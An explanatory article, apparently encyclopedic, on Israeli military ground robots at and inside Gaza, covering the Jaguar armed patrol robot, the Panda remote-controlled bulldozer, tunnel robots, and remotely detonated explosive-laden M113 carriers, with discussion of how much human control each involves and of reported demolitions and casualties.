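# Israeli military ground robots on the Gaza border and inside Gaza

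## The Jaguar patrol robot and what "semi-autonomous" means

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use several kinds of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) on the edge of the Gaza Strip and inside it. A UGV operates with nobody aboard, steered either remotely by a person or by its own software. Some carry guns, some are bulldozers, and some are old troop carriers that, by several accounts, deliver explosives. The Jaguar, which the army announced in April 2021, is an armed robot for patrolling the border.

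Gaza is a coastal strip with about two million inhabitants. Israel began building a barrier around it in 1994, according to The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard*, and has reinforced it ever since. The version finished in December 2021 has an upgraded fence, an underground wall with sensors to stop tunnels, a sea barrier, radar and command rooms, according to DW's *Israel completes 'iron wall' along Gaza border* (2021). The army's Gaza Division, which guards this perimeter, has faced crowds as well as militants. Weekly protests began at the fence in March 2018, and the army gave the division new non-lethal weapons to deal with them, as Lappin reported in *IDF rapidly developing non-lethal systems for Gaza border*.

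Since the ceasefire of October 2025, the effective boundary has been a line inside Gaza that both sides call the yellow line. The deal left Israeli troops in roughly 53% of the territory, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel now controls up to 70% of the Gaza Strip*. Israel's share grew to an estimated 64% by late April 2026 (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj 2026, *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home*) and to nearly 70% by July (NPR, *9 months into a ceasefire, Israel now controls nearly 70% of Gaza*). In August, Israel National News' *Did Israel quietly give up nearly 10% of Gaza?* (2026) relayed a report that Israel had withdrawn to the original 53%. Any such withdrawal did not last, since Ben Kimon and Halabi (2026) again put the share at about 64% on 11 October in *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say*. On 1 December the defence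 minister, Israel Katz, said that Israel would keep 70% until Hamas disarmed. The line now lies 1.5 to 6.5 km inside Gaza's eastern border, and the army has dug a ditch and built an embankment along its southern part, according to Xinhua's *Israel says to keep control of 70 pct of Gaza* (2026).

### Four functions

A patrol robot's work involves four tasks: driving, detecting people or objects, warning them, and firing. Either a person or the machine can do each task, and a machine that does one on its own does not necessarily do the others on its own.

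Under remote control, also called teleoperation, a person elsewhere performs all four functions while watching through the vehicle's cameras. A semi-autonomous machine performs at least one of them by itself and leaves the rest to people. The term is therefore not very informative unless the writer specifies which function is meant. For example, a vehicle that steers itself but carries a gun that a soldier aims and fires is semi-autonomous only in its driving. Autonomous fire is a much narrower term, meaning that a weapon selects a target and shoots it without a person deciding on that shot. The weapon doesn't have to be on a self-driving vehicle, so a gun fixed to a tower could be capable of autonomous fire.

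To fire a gun, a person or machine must choose a target, keep the gun aimed at it, and release the shot. If software keeps the gun aimed at a figure that a soldier has picked out, it automates only the second step, and the soldier still does the other two. Much of the confusion about the Jaguar comes from treating these steps as one.

### Patrol vehicles before the Jaguar

The army had put robots on this fence more than a decade earlier. The first was the Guardium, from G-NIUS, a joint venture of Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms maker, and the defence company Elbit Systems. It used the chassis of the TomCar, an off-road buggy. According to Defense Update's *Guardium Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)*, operators could run it from a command centre on routine patrols, and it could also drive itself on and off road. The same description says the vehicles could hold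 back suspects near the perimeter until soldiers arrived, or use "various forceful means", but does not specify who would choose between the two.

Shephard's *G-NIUS, Elbit Systems and IAI JV, to develop Next-Generation UGV* (2009) dates the army's use of the Guardium to 2008 and reports a contract for a successor, the Nahshon, with development to finish by 2011. "Use" may be an overstatement, because Defense News' *G-Nius Folds From Low Interest in Unmanned Ground Systems* describes both vehicles as prototypes in a pilot programme that the defence ministry had supported since 2008.

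Around 2015 the army announced a replacement for the Guardium, the Border Patroller, which G-NIUS made from a Ford F-350 pickup. Major Lior Tarbelsi, then head of robotics in the Ground Forces' weapons department, explained the change in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF expects UGVs robots to play ever greater roles in combat*. He said the truck could carry a remotely controlled weapon, reconnaissance gear and other components that would not fit on the Guardium, and would have better communications and a different control arrangement. He did not cite any fault in the Guardium's self-driving.

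The maker, G-NIUS, was a joint venture that IAI and Elbit ended in 2016. An Elbit executive told Defense News that it had drawn a great deal of interest "but no business to speak of". Both firms kept the right to use what they had learned from the venture in separate robotics work, and IAI went on to build the Jaguar.

### The machine

The army presented the Jaguar on 27 April 2021 in the IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021), a short web page that is still the fullest first-hand account in English. It credits the army and IAI jointly and quotes Zvi Yarom, who ran IAI's Land Systems Division, and Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Kuperstein, head of autonomy and robotics at the army's Land Technology Division. Yarom's division is part of ELTA Systems, an IAI subsidiary where IAI had concentrated its work on ground robots, according to Shephard's *IAI fixes its gaze on ground robotics*. The army and IAI spent about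 a year and a half developing the vehicle, as The Jerusalem Post's *New semi-autonomous robot to be deployed to Gaza border* reported in June 2021. The army counted the Jaguar among the robots in a project called the "smart and deadly" border.

The Jaguar is a small, six-wheeled vehicle that weighs 1.5 tons, according to The National Interest. Its electric motor gives off little heat, which makes it harder to spot with a thermal camera. It carries a 7.62 mm MAG machine gun that can fire while the vehicle is still or moving, along with high-resolution cameras, strong headlights, transmitters and a remotely controlled loudspeaker. Given a destination, it computes a route, drives there, and uses its sensors to find and avoid obstacles. It also recharges itself, but The National Interest says this takes a simple command and a charging station, so a person may still start the process.

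Self-driving of this kind is a technical achievement. The defence magazine Janes noted that land vehicles lagged behind autonomous aircraft and boats because rough ground is harder to cross than air or open water, and Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* repeated the point.

The gun sits on a Pitbull, a remote weapon station from the Israeli firm General Robotics. An operator aims and fires it from a screen. The mount weighs around 200 pounds (90 kg) and steadies the gun while the robot moves. According to The National Interest, its cameras can pick out a person at up to 1.2 km by day, or 800 metres at night with a thermal sight. The mount can hold the MAG with 400 rounds or a lighter 5.56 mm Negev machine gun with 500.

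Accounts differ on what happens if an enemy captures the Jaguar. The IDF wrote that it can "self-destruct". The Jerusalem Post described a transmitter that sends the vehicle's exact position to a drone so that the army can destroy the vehicle from the air. The National Interest mentioned both the transmitter and a device that disables sensitive parts. One vehicle could have all of these features, but only self-destruction would need an explosive charge on board, and the army has not published the mechanism.

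IAI also sells a larger vehicle, the Rex, which press reports sometimes mention alongside the Jaguar. It unveiled the Rex MK II at a London arms fair in September 2021. *DSEI 2021* (Fiorenza, 2021) describes a four-wheel-drive hybrid that carries up to 1.3 tonnes, compared with 350 kg for the first Rex. The load can be water, ammunition, stretchers, sensors, or a remote weapon station with a 7.62 mm or heavier .50-calibre machine gun. IAI offers the Rex as a general carrier that a customer may arm, whereas the Jaguar is a border sentry. By September 2026 the company was presenting a Rex MK3, according to Ynet's *Meet Panda, IDF’s driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire* (2026).

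The Defense Post's *Israel Deploys Semi-Autonomous Machine Gun Robot to Gaza Border* noted that a photograph of a Jaguar near the border fence circulated on 19 June 2021. The army confirmed the deployment to Shephard, which reported it in *Jaguar prowls into action*. A spokesperson added that more sensors and weapons would follow after an operational evaluation, which the army does not seem to have published.

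### "Independent robot", "full operational control"

Kuperstein called the Jaguar "an independent robot", but according to the same IDF page, observers and commanders keep "full operational control". These descriptions are compatible if they apply to different functions. Kuperstein's example of independence was charging, and the page's other example is driving. The page does not say that the robot decides to shoot. "Full operational control" presumably covers the gun, but the army did not explicitly say that a person must approve every shot.

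Other accounts describe both human control of the gun and automated aiming. In an army video that The National Interest quotes, a soldier explains that surveillance teams plan the missions and operate the vehicle on a commander's instructions, and that when a threat appears "there is always a person in the control room" to handle it. According to the article, the operator ordinarily makes the decision to fire, using a "touch and fire" screen, and the mount then tracks the moving target and corrects the aim. Shephard also described a gun controlled from a remote command post.

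The defence journalist Arie Egozie contradicts them in one line, also in The National Interest, writing that "where necessary, pre-programmed scenarios enable the UGV to fire autonomously". If this is accurate, the Jaguar has autonomous fire as an option. The evidence is thin, because Egozie names no official and does not describe the scenarios. Even if the software has the feature, the Gaza Division may not switch it on. The claim is still plausible. When IAI showed the Rex MK II a few months later, Rani Avni, deputy head of its autonomous systems division, said of such vehicles that "it is possible to make the weapon itself also autonomous". Avni called this a decision for the user and said that "the maturity of the system or the user is not there yet". According to Israel Hayom, the company told reporters that it was not offering the capability to customers.

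About six years earlier, the army had promised that a human operator would remain in the decision loop for firepower "in the coming decade", The Jerusalem Post reported. That decade ended around 2025. The soldier's remark in the video sets no time limit, but it is weaker in another respect, because a person can be present in a control room without deciding on each shot.

The evidence suggests that the Jaguar drives and recharges semi-autonomously, while a person controls its warnings and normally decides when it fires. The published descriptions are least clear about detection.

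### An illustration: a figure near the fence at night

This invented example applies the descriptions from 2021. A Jaguar is on patrol at two in the morning when a person on the Gaza side walks towards the fence.

A surveillance team plans the Jaguar's mission and sets a destination. The robot works out the route, drives it, and steers around rocks and ditches without help.

The thermal sight then picks up a warm shape, from at most 800 metres away. A soldier watching the feed may notice it, software may mark it and alert the soldier, or a radar elsewhere on the barrier may have already sent the vehicle there. NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) described soldiers watching video around the clock in a windowless room at the Nahal Oz base. The army wrote that the robot surveils the border "to identify and thwart terrorist activities", which is consistent with all three possibilities.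 The difference matters because an operator who responds to an alarm starts from the machine's suggestion, rather than judging the figure without any prompt.

Both militants and labourers desperate for work in Israel approach the fence, as Israel Hayom pointed out. No description of the Jaguar includes a way for it to tell them apart, so the operator has to judge from a thermal image. The operator has some time to do this, since a person walking at 5 km/h takes nearly ten minutes to cover 800 metres and a runner takes about three.

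The operator can use the loudspeaker to order the person back. The system is remote-controlled, so a human issues the order, though the words might be live or recorded. The army has not said whether the operator must warn the person before firing, how many times to repeat the warning, or what to do if the person seems not to hear it.

If the person keeps coming, the operator, perhaps after asking a commander, touches the figure on the screen and fires, while the mount keeps the weapon on target. The rank that must authorise the shot and the rules that would apply to an unarmed person are not public.

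The National Interest suggests that a pre-programmed firing mode might appeal to an army if the radio link fails just before this point. The vehicle might also stop, drive home or wait. Nobody has said publicly which of these a Jaguar does, and this gap in the record bears more directly than any other on whether a person always makes the decision to fire.

### A battalion's worth of guards

The army promoted the Jaguar as a substitute for soldiers on the border. The National Interest reported that the robots would "supposedly" take over routine patrols and reduce the guard force by one battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The article gives no source for this, and the army's page does not include that figure.

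The claim about releasing a battalion is hard to test because neither the army nor IAI appears to have published how many Jaguars there are. The known staffing needs suggest a smaller saving. According to The National Interest itself, a Jaguar would typically work with drones overhead and soldiers on foot, who watch from a safe vantage point. Ynet reported in 2026 that remotely operated vehicles in general still need one operator each, and IAI is only now developing a system that lets one person supervise several. If the Jaguar also needs its own operator, a vehicle patrolling day and night needs at least three, working eight-hour shifts, besides mechanics and commanders. Moving those soldiers from the fence to a control room would make them safer, but it would not free them for other duties.

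That comparison is now out of date. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas broke through the remotely watched border, Israel turned to holding ground with troops. By October 2026 it had two divisions and about 30 outposts in Gaza, and the army overall had added some 30 battalions and lengthened compulsory service to 32 months, according to Ben Kimon and Halabi. These increases reflect a war on several fronts, so they don't show that the Jaguar failed to save labour in 2021, but the demand for soldiers has since grown by far more than any saving.

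It is unclear whether the Jaguar is still in service. The last firm statement that the army was using it appeared in September 2021, in the report on the Rex by Israel Hayom and the Associated Press. Two later surveys of the army's robots, Calcalist's *Robots of war* (August 2024) and Israel Hayom's *Inside the IDF's robotic arsenal* (2024), don't mention it. The second lists the three "primary" ground systems as the Panda bulldozer and two small robots for explosives and tunnels. Both articles deal mainly with fighting inside Gaza, where a robot that patrols a fence would be of little use, and Calcalist notes that much of the arsenal is classified. The army may have retired the Jaguar, lost some on 7 October, kept it on the old fence or moved it to the yellow line. In July 2026 the army told al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj only that its defences in Gaza include "technological means".

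The price of a Jaguar also seems to be unpublished. There is no known report of one shooting at anybody, which is weak evidence that none has. Between the ceasefire and July 2026, Israeli forces killed around 200 Palestinians near the shifting lines, according to a United Nations count reported by NPR. The count is not broken down by weapon, so it would not show whether a Jaguar had killed any of them.

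## Driverless bulldozers and robots sent ahead of soldiers

Published accounts have rarely mentioned the Jaguar since 2021, and the army's best-known ground robot is now a driverless bulldozer. The army calls it the Panda, and IAI sells it as the RobDozer. IAI's subsidiary ELTA makes it by fitting sensors, computers and controls to an existing Caterpillar D9, the American bulldozer that the army has used in almost every campaign since 1967. An armoured D9 is over 8 metres long and about 4 metres high, with a blade in front and a ripper at the back for breaking concrete, according to the IDF's *How Does the D-9 Save Lives?* (2025).

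The D9 was an obvious candidate for conversion because its work is dangerous. Calcalist reported that bulldozers often move at the head of a force and take most of the fire, including rockets, anti-tank missiles and machine-gun rounds. They also run over any explosives in the road.

### How the Panda works

To drive the Panda remotely, the operator uses a rugged tablet and a controller much like a PlayStation's. The tablet shows the vehicle's route, nearby obstacles and live video from its sensors. Maayan, who heads the Panda project at ELTA and gave only a first name for security reasons, told Ynet in September 2026 that the team wanted operating it to feel somewhat like playing a computer game because young soldiers take to that easily.

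ELTA says the operator can also assign a task and leave the machine to carry it out. The company's examples are driving from one point to another, clearing a route, and building an earth barrier to set dimensions. The barrier is the most demanding of these, because the software presumably has to work out where to take soil from, guide the blade through many passes, and check the growing bank against the planned shape. Maayan said the machine does this more precisely than a person can at two in the morning, in fog or under fire.

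There is much better evidence that Pandas can be operated remotely than that they can carry out assigned tasks on their own. Reporters have watched them dig and manoeuvre with an empty cab, but at the demonstration Ynet attended, IAI said that somebody thousands of kilometres away was operating the vehicle, so the event did not establish that a Panda can finish a job alone. An officer in the Ground Forces' technological division told Calcalist in 2024 that remotely operated Pandas had uncovered powerful munitions buried in roads during combat.

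The army gave a longer list of tasks when it announced the Panda's use in Gaza in May 2024. Ynet reported that the machine could excavate, open paths, remove obstacles, build dirt barriers and tank firing positions, and demolish buildings, all "without human involvement". That phrase may only mean that nobody sits in the vehicle, since the IDF's *Innovation on the Modern Battlefield* (2023) describes a machine that specially trained personnel control remotely.

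In July 2024, an IAI official named Rani said in Breaking Defense's *For Israel, Gaza conflict is evolutionary ground for robotic vehicles* that the bulldozer had all the sensors needed for remote control and that the company was "doing some activities to avoid obstacles". Nine months later, Eglash (2025) wrote in *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war* that humans still operated such vehicles and that future versions could be autonomous. ELTA may have made real progress between then and September 2026, but the claim that a Panda clears a route or builds a barrier by itself comes from the company, and no outside account appears to describe one doing so in Gaza.

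### From presentation to combat

The army presented the Panda on 6 September 2023, a month before the Hamas attack. Its chief combat engineering officer, Brigadier General Ido Mizrachi, said it was for dealing with the explosives and traps that enemies set in cities. Its operational use in Gaza was announced in May 2024. By that August, the defence ministry had ordered conversion kits worth about 100 million shekels ($26 million) from IAI, according to Calcalist, which did not report the number of kits. Each kit must be fitted to a D9, so the size of the fleet also depends on deliveries from Caterpillar. A pause in US sales interrupted those deliveries.

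Eglash reported that in spring 2025 IAI let journalists watch a Panda turn over soil at a test site in central Israel while its operator controlled it from a military exhibition in Alabama. The distance causes little delay. A signal in an optical cable takes roughly a tenth of a second to go from Israel to Alabama and back, and a bulldozer at walking pace moves about 14 cm in that time. Processing the video adds some more, but this is manageable with a slow machine. The demonstration did not test whether the link would survive jamming or a damaged antenna, which matter more than distance in a war.

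Israel was not the first country to use remote-controlled machines in combat, since Germany sent the Goliath, a small remotely steered demolition vehicle, into battle in the Second World War. Ynet's report of May 2024 nevertheless described the Israeli army's use of ground robots as the first significant involvement of such robots in combat anywhere. Andrew Fox, a retired British major at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, told Eglash that Israel was probably the first to use remote-controlled combat machinery in an active war zone. The Panda was not the army's first driverless bulldozer either. An older remote-controlled D9, nicknamed Black Thunder, served in the Gaza offensive of 2008–09, according to Israeli press coverage at the time.

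The narrower claim that the army now uses more robots than before is better supported. An Israeli military official told Eglash that the army had used robotic tools "for over a decade, but in very small numbers", and now used them in large-scale warfare. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025), Yaron Sarig, who heads the ministry's office for AI and autonomy, went further, saying that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems". Sarig's figure combines drones and ground robots, with no separate number for either. It also seems to include many machines that a person steers.

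### One operator, several machines

A Panda generally still needs its own operator. IAI wants to move to what it calls a "one-to-many" model, in which one person would supervise a group that might include bulldozers, reconnaissance vehicles and supply convoys. The vehicles would communicate and coordinate their movements, and the supervisor would step in when necessary.

IAI has already combined different kinds of vehicle. Lappin's *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* describes a company video from October 2024 that shows unmanned D9s and M113 armoured carriers in what looks like the Gaza Strip. The company calls the combination a "robotic combat task force" and says it includes unmanned aircraft, though the video doesn't show any. Amir Geva, an IAI executive, said the technology had let the army carry out "fully robotic combat missions", such as clearing paths, bridging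 and dealing with improvised bombs. "Fully robotic" could mean that nobody rides in the vehicles but a separate soldier steers each one. Neither Geva's statement nor the video shows one person running the group.

If one person supervised four bulldozers, and each needed help for 12 minutes of every hour at random times, at least two would need help at once about 18% of the time, or 11 minutes an hour. During those minutes, at least one bulldozer would have to wait or carry on without guidance. These numbers are invented, and the overlap would probably be worse in combat, because an ambush or a jammed radio would cause trouble for all four vehicles at once. Waiting is also a poor option for a bulldozer that is blocking the only cleared road.

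A supervisor also depends on the machines to report problems. Software can easily detect that a track has stopped turning, but recognising that a building on its task list has people in it is much harder. Published descriptions of the Panda mention obstacles but not whether its sensors can distinguish a person from rubble. An operator driving one bulldozer looks at the wall before pushing it over, whereas someone supervising four might have approved the task an hour earlier and be looking at another screen. This would matter little for work on an earth bank in an empty field, but with demolition or an armed vehicle, the last human judgement could come well before the harm. IAI has not published how many vehicles one person would supervise, or which actions would need fresh approval.

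### Robots for tunnels and buildings

A D9 cannot go down a shaft or up a staircase, so the army sends smaller machines into those places. Soldiers have used one of them, the Micro Tactical Ground Robot (MTGR) from the Israeli firm Roboteam, to check Hamas tunnels for explosives. Roboteam says it is light, climbs stairs and sends back video from all sides. Calcalist also described the Rooster, a small drone inside a metal cage that rolls along the floor where it can't hover and can warn of toxic gas. Calcalist credits the Rooster to Roboteam, although another Israeli company, Robotican, sells a drone of that name. Janes noted that army footage of an exercise appeared to show Roboteam's Probot, another unmanned vehicle, but that is not evidence of its use in Gaza.

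Operators generally steer these robots with a touchscreen or joystick. This is difficult in tunnels because radio signals travel badly through soil and concrete. A robot far underground needs a cable, a chain of relays, or software that lets it continue when it loses contact. Calcalist reported that some robots can explore kilometres of tunnel while sending live video, but it did not explain how they stay connected.

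In November 2026 Mike LeBlanc, president of the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries, told the *Financial Times* that the company was discussing a sale of up to 1,000 of its Phantom humanoid robots to the IDF. *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (Even Chen, 2026) summarised the claims. LeBlanc said he had met senior officers in September and toured tunnels in Gaza with a Phantom MK1. The robots would look for tripwires, neutralise booby traps, and open doors in place of a soldier who doesn't know who is behind them. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, is an investor in the company and its chief strategic adviser.

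Israel has not confirmed any of this. The army referred the newspaper to the defence ministry, which declined to comment, and nobody has published a contract or a delivery date. *The Telegraph* wrote that Israel was expected to buy the robots, while the *Financial Times* described only preliminary talks. The press has reported unit prices of $150,000 and $300,000, so a thousand robots would cost between $150 million and $300 million. The lower sum is nearly six times the value of the 2024 order for Panda kits.

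The MK1 does not look ready for a tunnel. The BBC visited the company and reported in June 2026 that the robot it saw ran without an internal battery, had no seal against water or dust, and could not get up after a fall. Its hands had limited grip and movement, according to Even Chen's summary. Limited hands weaken the case for a humanoid in particular, because the much simpler MTGR already climbs stairs and carries cameras, and a humanoid would mainly add the ability to handle doors, wires and tools.

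Foundation has since presented a successor, the MK2, which is protected against rain and dust and can carry up to 91 kg, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The company plans early production for the start of 2027, but it ran short of cash in late October and paid staff late. It says a human should keep the final decision on the use of force, but it has not ruled out armed versions for the US military. An order of 1,000 would be a large commitment to a product not yet in production.

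### The army's robotics units in late 2026

The army is expanding the organisation behind the robots it already uses. In August 2026 it told the robotics unit in its Technological and Logistics Directorate to buy more robots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir holds meeting with General Staff Forum on building IDF*. In October it was also setting up a robotics brigade, according to Ben Kimon (2026) in *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth*. Two infantry brigades, Golani and Nahal, are each to get a battalion that specialises in drones, robotics and surveillance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to form specialized infantry battalions within Golani, Nahal brigades*.

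The chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, wants a new branch for unmanned systems and AI. He said these systems would work beside manned teams "or in independent missions", according to CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*. JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* reported that he had ordered the branch to open at Chanukah, which began on 4 December 2026. Two days before the holiday, he still described it as work in progress, according to Sky News Arabia's *الجيش الإسرائيلي يستعد لإنشاء قيادة عسكرية لشعبة "الفضاء*.

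On 4 November Zamir said that the army now frequently sends robots into battle spaces before soldiers. He was visiting the northern command and talking mainly about fighting Hezbollah in Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*. The accompanying video shows a drone, so some of these robots may be aircraft. According to the article, the army has also discussed robots for tunnels and possibly booby-trapped homes, and has mentioned remote-controlled vehicles that could ram Hezbollah or Hamas forces.

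A feature by Kan News, the news division of Israel's public broadcaster, deals more directly with Gaza and shows soldiers of the robotics unit working with joysticks and high-resolution screens. Arutz Sheva's *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים* (2026), which presented the film on 22 November, says that the robots can demolish buildings, kill militants and scan enemy territory while their operators stay kilometres from the front. It also says that more and more of them are going into action in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank. Neither this text nor Zamir's remarks include the number of robots or missions.

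### Lives saved and buildings demolished

ELTA's main argument for the Panda is that it has "literally saved lives". Maayan told Ynet that vehicles had come back from battle with their driver compartments completely destroyed by direct hits. If so, this is good evidence, because anyone inside would very likely have been killed or seriously injured. Maayan works for the manufacturer, but the claim is specific and fits independent reports that bulldozers attract heavy fire.

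It is hard to say how many lives driverless bulldozers have saved, because neither ELTA nor the army seems to have published a count of destroyed cabs or soldiers saved. The army's page on the D9 refers to "thousands of lives", but that figure covers every version of the bulldozer since 1967, nearly all with a driver aboard, and the page does not explain the estimate.

Even a full count of wrecked machines would overstate the number of crews spared, because some of the missions would never have been given to a driver. A security official told Calcalist that there were tasks commanders "would have thought ten times before carrying out", and that they could now send these tools to do them. If, for example, ten Pandas lost their cabs but commanders would have sent a manned bulldozer on only six of the missions, the machines spared six crews. The other four were wrecked doing work that the army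 would otherwise have avoided or done in another way.

The official meant the remark as praise, but it also supports an objection to the Panda. Danger to a driver helps restrain commanders from ordering demolitions, and a driverless machine removes that danger. The army included destroying buildings among the Panda's tasks from the start. Israeli soldiers have told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the army systematically flattened buildings in Gaza, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced their accounts. One of the soldiers, A., who served several tours in Gaza, described remotely controlled D9s and smaller bulldozers placing explosives.

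This makes the objection plausible but doesn't show how much of the destruction would have been avoided without Pandas. They are probably responsible for a small part of it. The official who praised them also wanted "much more" of them, and the army was buying many ordinary D9s at the same time. Manned bulldozers, air strikes and explosives can all level a street. In areas that Israeli troops already hold, a driver faces less danger, so removing the driver has less effect on the decision to demolish. The effect should be largest in contested neighbourhoods, where a commander might otherwise have left a suspect building standing or called for an air strike.

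Each remote-controlled vehicle currently needs its own operator, which also limits how much the army can demolish by remote control. If one soldier could control several bulldozers at once, the army could run several times as many with the same number of soldiers.

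## Remote-controlled armoured carriers loaded with explosives

The army first used Pandas to deliver large explosive charges by remote control. This was expensive because the bulldozers suffered too much damage, according to a September 2025 Army Radio report summarised in JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*. The army replaced them with the M113, an American armoured personnel carrier from the 1970s, of which it had about 5,000. Soldiers drive the carrier into position and set off the charge by remote control. Palestinians call these vehicles "booby-trapped robots".

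### From supply vehicle to bomb

An army photograph in The National's *Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza may have been remote-controlled bombs* shows an unmanned M113 being tested in 2013. During the war in Gaza in summer 2014, the army used one to take supplies to troops. It could carry about four tons at up to 50 km/h, according to Israel Hayom's *Historic first*, and soldiers drove it from a control vehicle inside Israel with a steering wheel, pedals and a screen. In the same war, an anti-tank missile hit a manned M113 and killed seven soldiers, which renewed criticism of the army for still sending troops into battle in M113s.

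Accounts differ on when the army turned the M113 into a weapon. Rapaport, in *Israel to flood Gaza City with explosive-laden robots, report says*, cited the newspaper Maariv, which dated the tactic to the period after the 2014 war. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army's Technological and Logistics Directorate developed it at the start of the war in October 2023. The public evidence begins in February 2024, when the Italian agency RID cited unnamed sources close to the army, according to Globes' *Israel deploying unmanned M113 APCs in Gaza Strip*. *With booby-trapped robots loaded with explosives, Israel escalates killing and destruction*, by the Geneva-based rights group Euro-Med Monitor, dates the first use to May 2024 in the Jabalia refugee camp. Rapaport wrote that the army initially denied using the carriers.

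Ynet's *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza* reported that the army later used the carriers in Lebanon too, and that people in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem had felt blasts from Gaza. A soldier who had recently served in Rafah, in southern Gaza, said in +972 Magazine's *'Render it unusable'* in spring 2025 that one or two carriers exploded there every night. The army used them most between August and October 2025, as it advanced into Gaza City. Officers told The Jerusalem Post in September that use had tripled on the orders of Major General Yaniv Asor, the head of Southern Command.

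There is less information about the period since the ceasefire. An undated news flash from the Israeli site Walla, apparently from 2026, relays a Palestinian report that the army set off three booby-trapped vehicles in eastern Gaza. According to The Express Tribune's *Israel drops explosives packaged in boxes in Gaza* (2026), residents described a different method in November 2026, in which drones drop boxes of explosives onto buildings and the army then detonates them remotely.

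In the original method, the explosion destroys the carrier. Israel National News, citing the same Army Radio item, reported that the army's Ground Technology Brigade then developed a device that lets the vehicle leave a container of explosives at the target and withdraw before the blast. This makes the tactic cheaper, because the army can reuse a carrier that survives, and harder to investigate, because a carrier that withdraws leaves no wreck.

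### What "autonomously" means here

Soldiers told the Israeli journalist Yaniv Kubovich that the army sends a carrier "autonomously" into a street or building, according to +972 Magazine. Israel National News also wrote that the vehicles "operate autonomously".

Most detailed accounts describe remote control rather than autonomy. The Jerusalem Post reported that soldiers detonate the carriers remotely and can also drive them remotely, though they sometimes tow them into position or use robots to place them. Rami Abu Zbida, a Palestinian researcher on military affairs, gave Mohanna a similar description in *'Explosive robots' lead Israel's assault on Gaza city, say residents*. Shephard Media's *Israeli Defence Forces aims to make remote-controlled ground systems autonomous* describes remote control as the method in use and autonomy as a goal of the army's emergency programme for such vehicles.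 The soldiers who said "autonomously" probably meant that nobody was aboard.

The carriers may still partly drive themselves. According to Lappin, the M113 was the test vehicle for Carmel, an army programme to develop autonomous functions for ground vehicles, and the army chose IAI in 2021 to continue the programme. Rani, an IAI official, declined to discuss the M113 with Breaking Defense, but said of converted vehicles in general that they get a kind of "brain" to help them and their remote operators make decisions. A carrier might therefore hold a course or steer around rubble without an operator's help. No published account describes one that picks its own target or decides when to explode.

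The army is also developing versions for combat and for supply, a role the M113 also had in 2014. Israel National News wrote that the combat version would have machine guns "capable of identifying and engaging terrorists with precision fire". Read literally, this describes autonomous fire, but it could also mean that an operator identifies a person through the vehicle's camera and shoots, as with the Jaguar. JNS, summarising the same broadcast, mentioned only "fire support", and neither outlet reported who would decide to fire. According to Lappin, observers have already seen M113s in Gaza with remote weapon stations and unusual antennas, which suggests that an operator would control the gun.

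A senior officer told Army Radio to imagine what 100 robotic carriers could do if they entered an area ahead of troops. With one operator per vehicle, that would take 100 operators.

### The Reuters investigation

*How Israel's multi-ton truck bombs ripped through Gaza City* (Le Poidevin, Abu Alkas and al-Mughrabi, 2025), a Reuters investigation published on 31 December, is the most careful account of the carriers' use. It focuses on the Gaza City districts of Tel al-Hawa and Sabra in the six weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October. Reuters spoke to three Israeli security sources, a retired Israeli brigadier general, a reservist, Gazan authorities and seven residents, and consulted three military experts. Two of the experts examined Reuters footage and confirmed the wreckage of at least two exploded carriers. One explosion had thrown a track weighing hundreds of kilograms onto the roof of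 a multi-storey building.

The experts estimated that each carrier held between one and three tons of explosives, based on the space in the cabin and the state of the wreckage. Two of them said such an explosion could approach the power of the Mark 84, a 2,000-pound American bomb that is among the largest Israel drops from aircraft. They thought the explosion could bring down a multi-storey building.

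Satellite images showed that about 650 buildings standing in the two districts and nearby areas on 1 September were gone by 11 October. The army was also using air strikes and bulldozers there, and Reuters could not establish which weapon had destroyed most of the buildings or how many carriers the army had detonated. The two wrecks prove that the army used explosive carriers in these neighbourhoods, but they give little indication of how much of the damage the carriers caused.

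One of the homes belonged to Hesham Badawi, who said that a carrier destroyed all five storeys on 14 September and left him and 41 relatives homeless. He heard at least five carriers explode, about five minutes apart, from a few hundred metres away. He said he had received no warning. The experts identified the remains of at least one carrier in footage of the area, which supports part of his account. Reuters could not verify his whole account or find out what the army had been targeting, and the army did not answer questions about the incident. Residents, Israeli security sources and Gazan authorities agreed that people had left before most, but not all, of the demolitions.

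### How many carriers?

Euro-Med Monitor published the most detailed figures, in *Around 300 Gaza residential units destroyed each day* at the start of September 2025 and *Israel detonates 17 booby-trapped vehicles daily in Gaza City* three weeks later. The table compares these figures with other counts.

| Who gave the figure | Period in 2025 | Carriers detonated |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza's civil defence, to Mohanna | Up to 23 August, Zeitoun district only | More than 50 |
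| Gaza's Government Media Office, cited by Rapaport | 13 August to 3 September | At least 100, or about five a day |
| Euro-Med Monitor | Around 1 September | Nearly 15 a day |
| Army Radio, relayed by Israel National News | A few days in September | "Dozens" of uses a day |
| Euro-Med Monitor | Week to 21 September | About 120, or 17 a day |
| Gaza's civil defence, to Le Poidevin and colleagues | August to the ceasefire | Hundreds, with up to 20 on some days |

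The army could settle the question from its own records, but it did not reply when Reuters asked for a number. The Army Radio figure probably comes from officers with access to those records, but they were proud of the weapon, which the army was considering for the Israel Security Prize, so they had a reason to round up.

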